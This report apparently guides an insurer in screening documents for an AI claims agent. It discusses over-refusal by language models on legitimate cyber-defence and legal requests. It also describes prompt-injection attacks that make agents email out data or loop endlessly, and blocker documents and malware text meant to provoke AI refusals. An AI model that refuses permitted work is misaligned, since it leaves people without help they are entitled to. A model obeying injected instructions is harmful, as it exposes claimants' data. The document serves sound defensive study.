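Software can also limit the agent to the tools that a task requires. For a request to summarise a claim, it would switch off email and payments before the agent opens the form. The protection depends on which tools remain available. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a restricted environment that still allows outgoing email, so an injected instruction can send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A rule about which data may go to which recipient would catch that, but someone has to write the rule and keep it up to date.

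### Asking a person to confirm

When a rule blocks an action, the system can ask someone to approve it. In Willison's account of CaMeL, an email to a known address goes out automatically, but one to an unknown address needs the user's consent. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that frequent requests cause fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, rules blocked 27% of harmless tasks. An insurer that asked for approval at each block would face about 270 unnecessary requests for every 1,000 similar harmless tasks.

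Good default rules would reduce the number of approval requests, and each request can be more useful than "Send this payment?" Because CaMeL tracks where each value came from, the insurer's software could show the handler that the account number came from the claim form and differs from the one on file. The handler would then have something specific to check. A summary written by the agent would be a poor substitute, since planted text might have influenced it.

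### Whether detection is still needed

Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless as a security measure, because attackers will search for the 1% that work. He welcomes CaMeL partly because it doesn't add another AI model to judge the first. Even without a determined attacker, there is a strong case against acting on a detector's flags when an agent's permissions are narrow. In the earlier example, refusing flagged documents was worthwhile when a successful attack caused a loss of 995, but not when the loss was 95. If a payment cap and restricted file access reduced the loss to 95, the insurer would do better to process the flagged documents.

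Some jobs can't be done with such narrow permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that real agents often have to decide what to do from what they read, and that most benchmarks avoid such tasks by putting the full instructions in the user's request. This makes defences that isolate the agent from its documents look better than they would on real tasks. For example, a handler might tell the claims agent to arrange whatever repairs the surveyor's report recommends. The agent can't do this if a rule stops the report from influencing its plan.

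Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on information the agent discovers as it works. None of the eight defences they tested gave strong protection while keeping the agent useful and fast. Defences that control actions could make the agent cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that it was unusable for complex tasks. Cheaper defences that work on the text failed against sophisticated attacks. For agents with broad powers, a detector is therefore worth having as an additional layer, as Liu also recommends. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and against any product that claims to stop injection altogether.

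Even an insurer that gives its model narrow permissions has reason to look for attacks, since a failed attack is still evidence about the claimant. David C recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can expose them. A blocked payment to an unfamiliar account is a warning even if nothing in the document's wording was recognised as an attack.

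Permissions also do little against text that wastes the agent's time. Researchers have demonstrated injections that trap agents in endless loops or make them reason at excessive length, and none of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey protects against this. Ordinary limits on time and spending for each claim would contain the damage, but they could also cut off an honest claim that needed unusually long processing. David C suggests that a language model may not suit the job if an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures.

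## What does over-rejection cost in AI systems, and what should follow a refusal?

Every gate rejects some acceptable inputs, and the harm depends largely on what happens next. In American hospital laboratories, a fifth of rejected specimens had no replacement after six hours. The best field evidence on AI systems comes from eye clinics, where screening software rejects photographs it classes as too poor to read.

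### Eye screening in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google software. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read their retinal photographs. The software could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

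Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness refused more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took of patients' eyes, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and set a quality threshold to keep it accurate, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses were frustrated when the software refused photographs they believed showed healthy eyes, and some lost time retaking or editing them. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, so every retake lengthened the queue.

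The researchers changed what followed a refusal. Eye specialists began to review refused photographs alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without requiring the software to accept worse photographs.

### How often eye-screening software refuses photographs

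Refusal rates in other programmes ranged from 3% to 24% in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of deployed systems. In the Retisalud screening programme, only 4 of 1,996 photographs were unusable, according to *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the software was too strict or the photographs were bad, but in the four studies below, people also judged the photographs.

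| Where | Sample | Software refused | People judged unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 45 sites | 4,537 photographs | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Germany, diabetes hospital | 783 patients with photographs | 29.1% | About 27% |
| India, public health centre | 686 eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Denmark, 10 general practices | 183 patients | 0% | 18.6% |

The first row comes from *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which checked Google's software after it had screened more than 600,000 people. The software refused 947 photographs, while ophthalmologists found 596 ungradable. Even if the 947 included all 596, ophthalmologists could grade the other 351, or 37% of the software's refusals. Google had chosen a strict threshold so that the diagnostic model would receive better photographs.

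IDx-DR, the American software that the German hospital used, refused cases more often, but its refusals were better justified. Figures in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) suggest that ophthalmologists could grade only about one in six of the cases it refused.

The last two programs made the opposite mistake. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software recognised only about 8% of the 50 eyes that human graders found ungradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a Danish program that can warn of poor image quality but never did. It missed retinopathy in five of 19 affected eyes, and two of those five photographs were ungradable. However, the 18.6% of photographs classed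 as ungradable may overstate the number of bad ones. Two checkers disagreed about 10.8% of all photographs, and the researchers classed every disagreement as ungradable, so both checkers rejected only about 8%.

Strict thresholds affect older people most. Google's software refused photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. In Germany, patients with refused photographs had a mean age of 61, compared with 46 for those who got a result. Cataracts and small pupils make eyes harder to photograph, so this difference could arise even if the software isn't biased. Older patients still have to make more of the extra journeys.

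### Refusing a photograph or grading it anyway

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran two programs on photographs of the same 1,716 patients at the German hospital. IDx-DR gives no result if the photographs are poor. RetCAD warns of poor quality but still scores the severity of the retinopathy. Eye doctors also examined every patient, so the researchers could work out whom each program would have referred and whom it would have missed. They assumed the hospital would refer everyone without a result.

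| Program | Patients refused for image quality | Patients referred | Moderate or severe cases missed | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 438 | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 0 (120 flagged) | 369 | 80 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold for referral | 0 (120 flagged) | 766 | 15 | 2 |

IDx-DR had refused the photographs of nearly half the patients it referred. RetCAD with the lower threshold referred 134 fewer people than IDx-DR and did not miss a greater number of severe cases. Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The two programs also differ in ways other than how they treat poor photographs. Even so, grading a poor photograph cautiously can be a reasonable alternative to refusing it.

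Ignoring the patients IDx-DR refused to grade would have been much worse than referring them all. The system gave no result for 571 patients, including 133 with missing or incomplete photographs. Its published detection rates imply that 130 of the 571 (23%) had moderate or severe retinopathy, compared with 16% of the patients it graded. If the hospital had treated "no result" as "no disease", it would have missed 130 of its 313 moderate and severe cases for that reason alone.

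Many accuracy figures leave out patients whose images could not be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. A recent study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, also measures accuracy only on good photographs. For the same reason, an insurer comparing document-reading products should ask how many documents each product refused, as well as its error rate on those it accepted.

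### Legitimate work that language models refuse

A language model can also refuse a legible document because of its subject. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them, with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a model designed with a focus on safety.

Removing words such as "exploit" or "payload" from requests would not prevent most refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, and the models refused 30.5% of requests containing it, compared with 11.2% of the others. But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, and that those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals.

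Telling the model who is asking may not reduce refusals either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt claimed legal authority, and it cites a similar result for authorised security work. An insurer that handles claims for hacking or assault should test its model on past claims of those kinds, because a note saying the work is legitimate could increase refusals.

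Outright refusals of medical questions are now rare in some leading models. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili (six questions) and 2% in Zulu (eight). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These counts exclude replies that gave some information, however evasive, so they are a lower limit on unhelpful answers. The gap between languages was small, but an English-only test could easily miss it.

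A low refusal rate is no use if the model also accepts requests it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts and on a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes deciding which security requests to refuse by weighing the harm a request could do against its value to defenders, including how often legitimate users make it. A request to scan a company's code for weaknesses could come from its own staff or from an intruder, so the wording alone isn't enough to decide whether to refuse it.

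### Refusals provoked on purpose

Attackers can exploit a model's tendency to refuse. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents, which an attacker adds to a searchable collection so that the system refuses to answer a particular question. The system may respond that it has too little information or that an answer would be unsafe. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can also block legitimate users' requests by triggering false alarms in safety filters.

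Outright refusals are at least easy to notice. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (*Beyond Explicit Refusals*, 2026) generated documents that instead make a system give fluent answers with no useful information. An insurer that counted only refusals would miss this attack.

Criminals have already tried to provoke refusals. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that begins with text apparently meant to make an AI scanner stop before it reaches the harmful code. Conventional scanning still works on the file. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that the trick becomes dangerous when an automated scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the same error a hospital would make if it treated ungradable eye photographs as evidence of healthy eyes.

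An insurer's software should therefore record a refusal as its own outcome, separate from "safe" and "fraudulent". If a model refuses one attachment, the software should continue processing the rest of the claim where possible. Otherwise, someone could block a claim by getting a single hostile page into the file. The insurer should also investigate any sudden rise in refusals, particularly if it affects one repair firm or one type of claim.

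### How much work the reviewers get

Sending refused documents to staff is practical only if the gate flags a small share of what arrives. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 documents a day and its gate flags 1% of them. At three minutes each, the 1,000 flagged documents take 50 hours to review, which is about a day's work for seven people. Six reviewers working seven hours each would fall 160 documents behind every day.

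Most of the flagged documents that reviewers see will be harmless. If one document in 1,000 is bad, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 bad documents. A gate that flags 1,000 documents from that batch and catches 80% of the bad ones will flag 80 bad documents and 920 good ones. Someone who reviews 140 flagged documents a day will find about 11 bad ones if they miss none.

Reviewers may start to ignore alarms under such conditions, as Axelsson expected. Even careful experts disagree. The two Danish photograph checkers agreed on 89.2% of images, but kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.53. They were specialists working on a study, so their results don't measure how well tired staff would do near the end of a long queue.

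The insurer can measure this by adding known bad documents to the queue. Twenty a day would take one extra hour of review and give 100 test cases in a working week. If reviewers passed 30 of them, their miss rate would be about 30%. The insurer should also compare results from the start and end of shifts.

Permission requests need a similar test. If staff approve 98% of an agent's requests, they may be careless, or nearly all of the requests may be harmless. Simulated requests to pay an unknown account would help distinguish the two.

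Reviewers shouldn't have to handle faults that the sender can fix. If half of the 1,000 flags are for blurred pages and the software immediately prompts senders for new photographs, the daily workload falls to 25 hours, plus time for the pages that fail again. Limits on submissions per sender also matter, because anyone who submits 500 documents designed to be flagged can add 25 hours of work.

### Telling the sender and letting them try again

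The sender needs to know why the insurer refused a document. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, and 72% had identical wording: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A claimant who received that message wouldn't know whether to take another photograph, send a different form or give up. Refusals from newer models more often include a reason.

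For the blurred invoice, the message should say that the total is unreadable and ask for a photograph of the whole page in good light. For the tax form, it should say that a person will read it, because sending the same form again won't help. Messages about suspected attacks should give less detail, since telling the sender which words triggered the gate would help an attacker reword them. The insurer can say that it needs to check the document by hand and give a date for the decision. It shouldn't accuse the sender, who may have forwarded someone else's text without noticing it. The explanation should come from the check that the document failed, because a model that has read a hostile document might repeat whatever reason the document supplied.

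A second attempt works best while the sender still has the original. In the Indian programme, staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If all were ungradable, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again, and they referred the patient if the software still couldn't grade the eye. The German study allowed no retakes after the software refused the photographs, which probably raised its refusal rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* lists a national screening programme in which immediate feedback reduced the number of ungradable images.

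Practice also helps. At the German hospital, a medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break. Claimants rarely get that much practice, so an insurer's app should check the photograph before they submit it. After two failed attempts, a person should take over. That helps honest claimants who can't produce a better image and gives attackers fewer chances to test the gate.

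### Overrides and records

Some refusals will be wrong, so the sender needs a way to challenge them. The Colorado hospital let doctors phone to request a culture of a rejected specimen, while Munson Healthcare's blood bank allowed no exceptions. An insurer can vary the checks required for an override with the risk. A claims handler could accept a blurred invoice after confirming the total with the repair firm. A document that changes a bank account should require a second employee to confirm the change by calling a number already on file. After an override, the agent should still have only the permissions the task requires, because the person who approved the document may have missed something.

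For each refusal, the insurer should record which check failed, the software version, the score, the message sent and any override. It should also record whether the sender tried again and what happened to the claim, because otherwise an abandoned claim looks the same as a fraud that the gate prevented. If the insurer breaks the records down by language, age group and sender, it can see whether one rule turns away some customers far more often than others.

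### Checking samples of refused and accepted documents

Overrides can't be used to measure how many refusals are wrong, because only some people complain. The insurer should have staff examine a random sample of refused documents, including those nobody challenged. If 60 of 300 are acceptable, between about 16% and 25% of all refusals are probably mistakes, which is precise enough to decide whether the threshold needs changing.

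Accepted documents need random sampling as well as refused ones. About once a quarter, monitors of Google's software drew roughly 400 images at random from everything it had processed, so Brant and colleagues could find photographs it had wrongly refused and cases it had misjudged.

Bad documents among the accepted ones are harder to count because they are rare. Suppose staff examine 300 accepted documents and find nothing wrong. If 1% of accepted documents were bad, the chance of finding none would be

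0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if it accepts 99,000 documents a day, nearly 990 of them could still be bad. The 1% limit also holds only if staff recognise every bad document they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to Brant and colleagues' finding that the software referred all 146 patients with severe disease. With only 146 patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues also estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed about 450 others.

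Staff would have to examine about 30,000 accepted documents and find no attacks to show that fewer than one in 10,000 carries one. That would take 1,500 hours at three minutes per document. The insurer would learn more about rare attacks by sending test attacks through the gate and by examining a larger share of the documents that led to payments to new accounts. Test attacks can show which known methods get through, but not how often real attackers use them.
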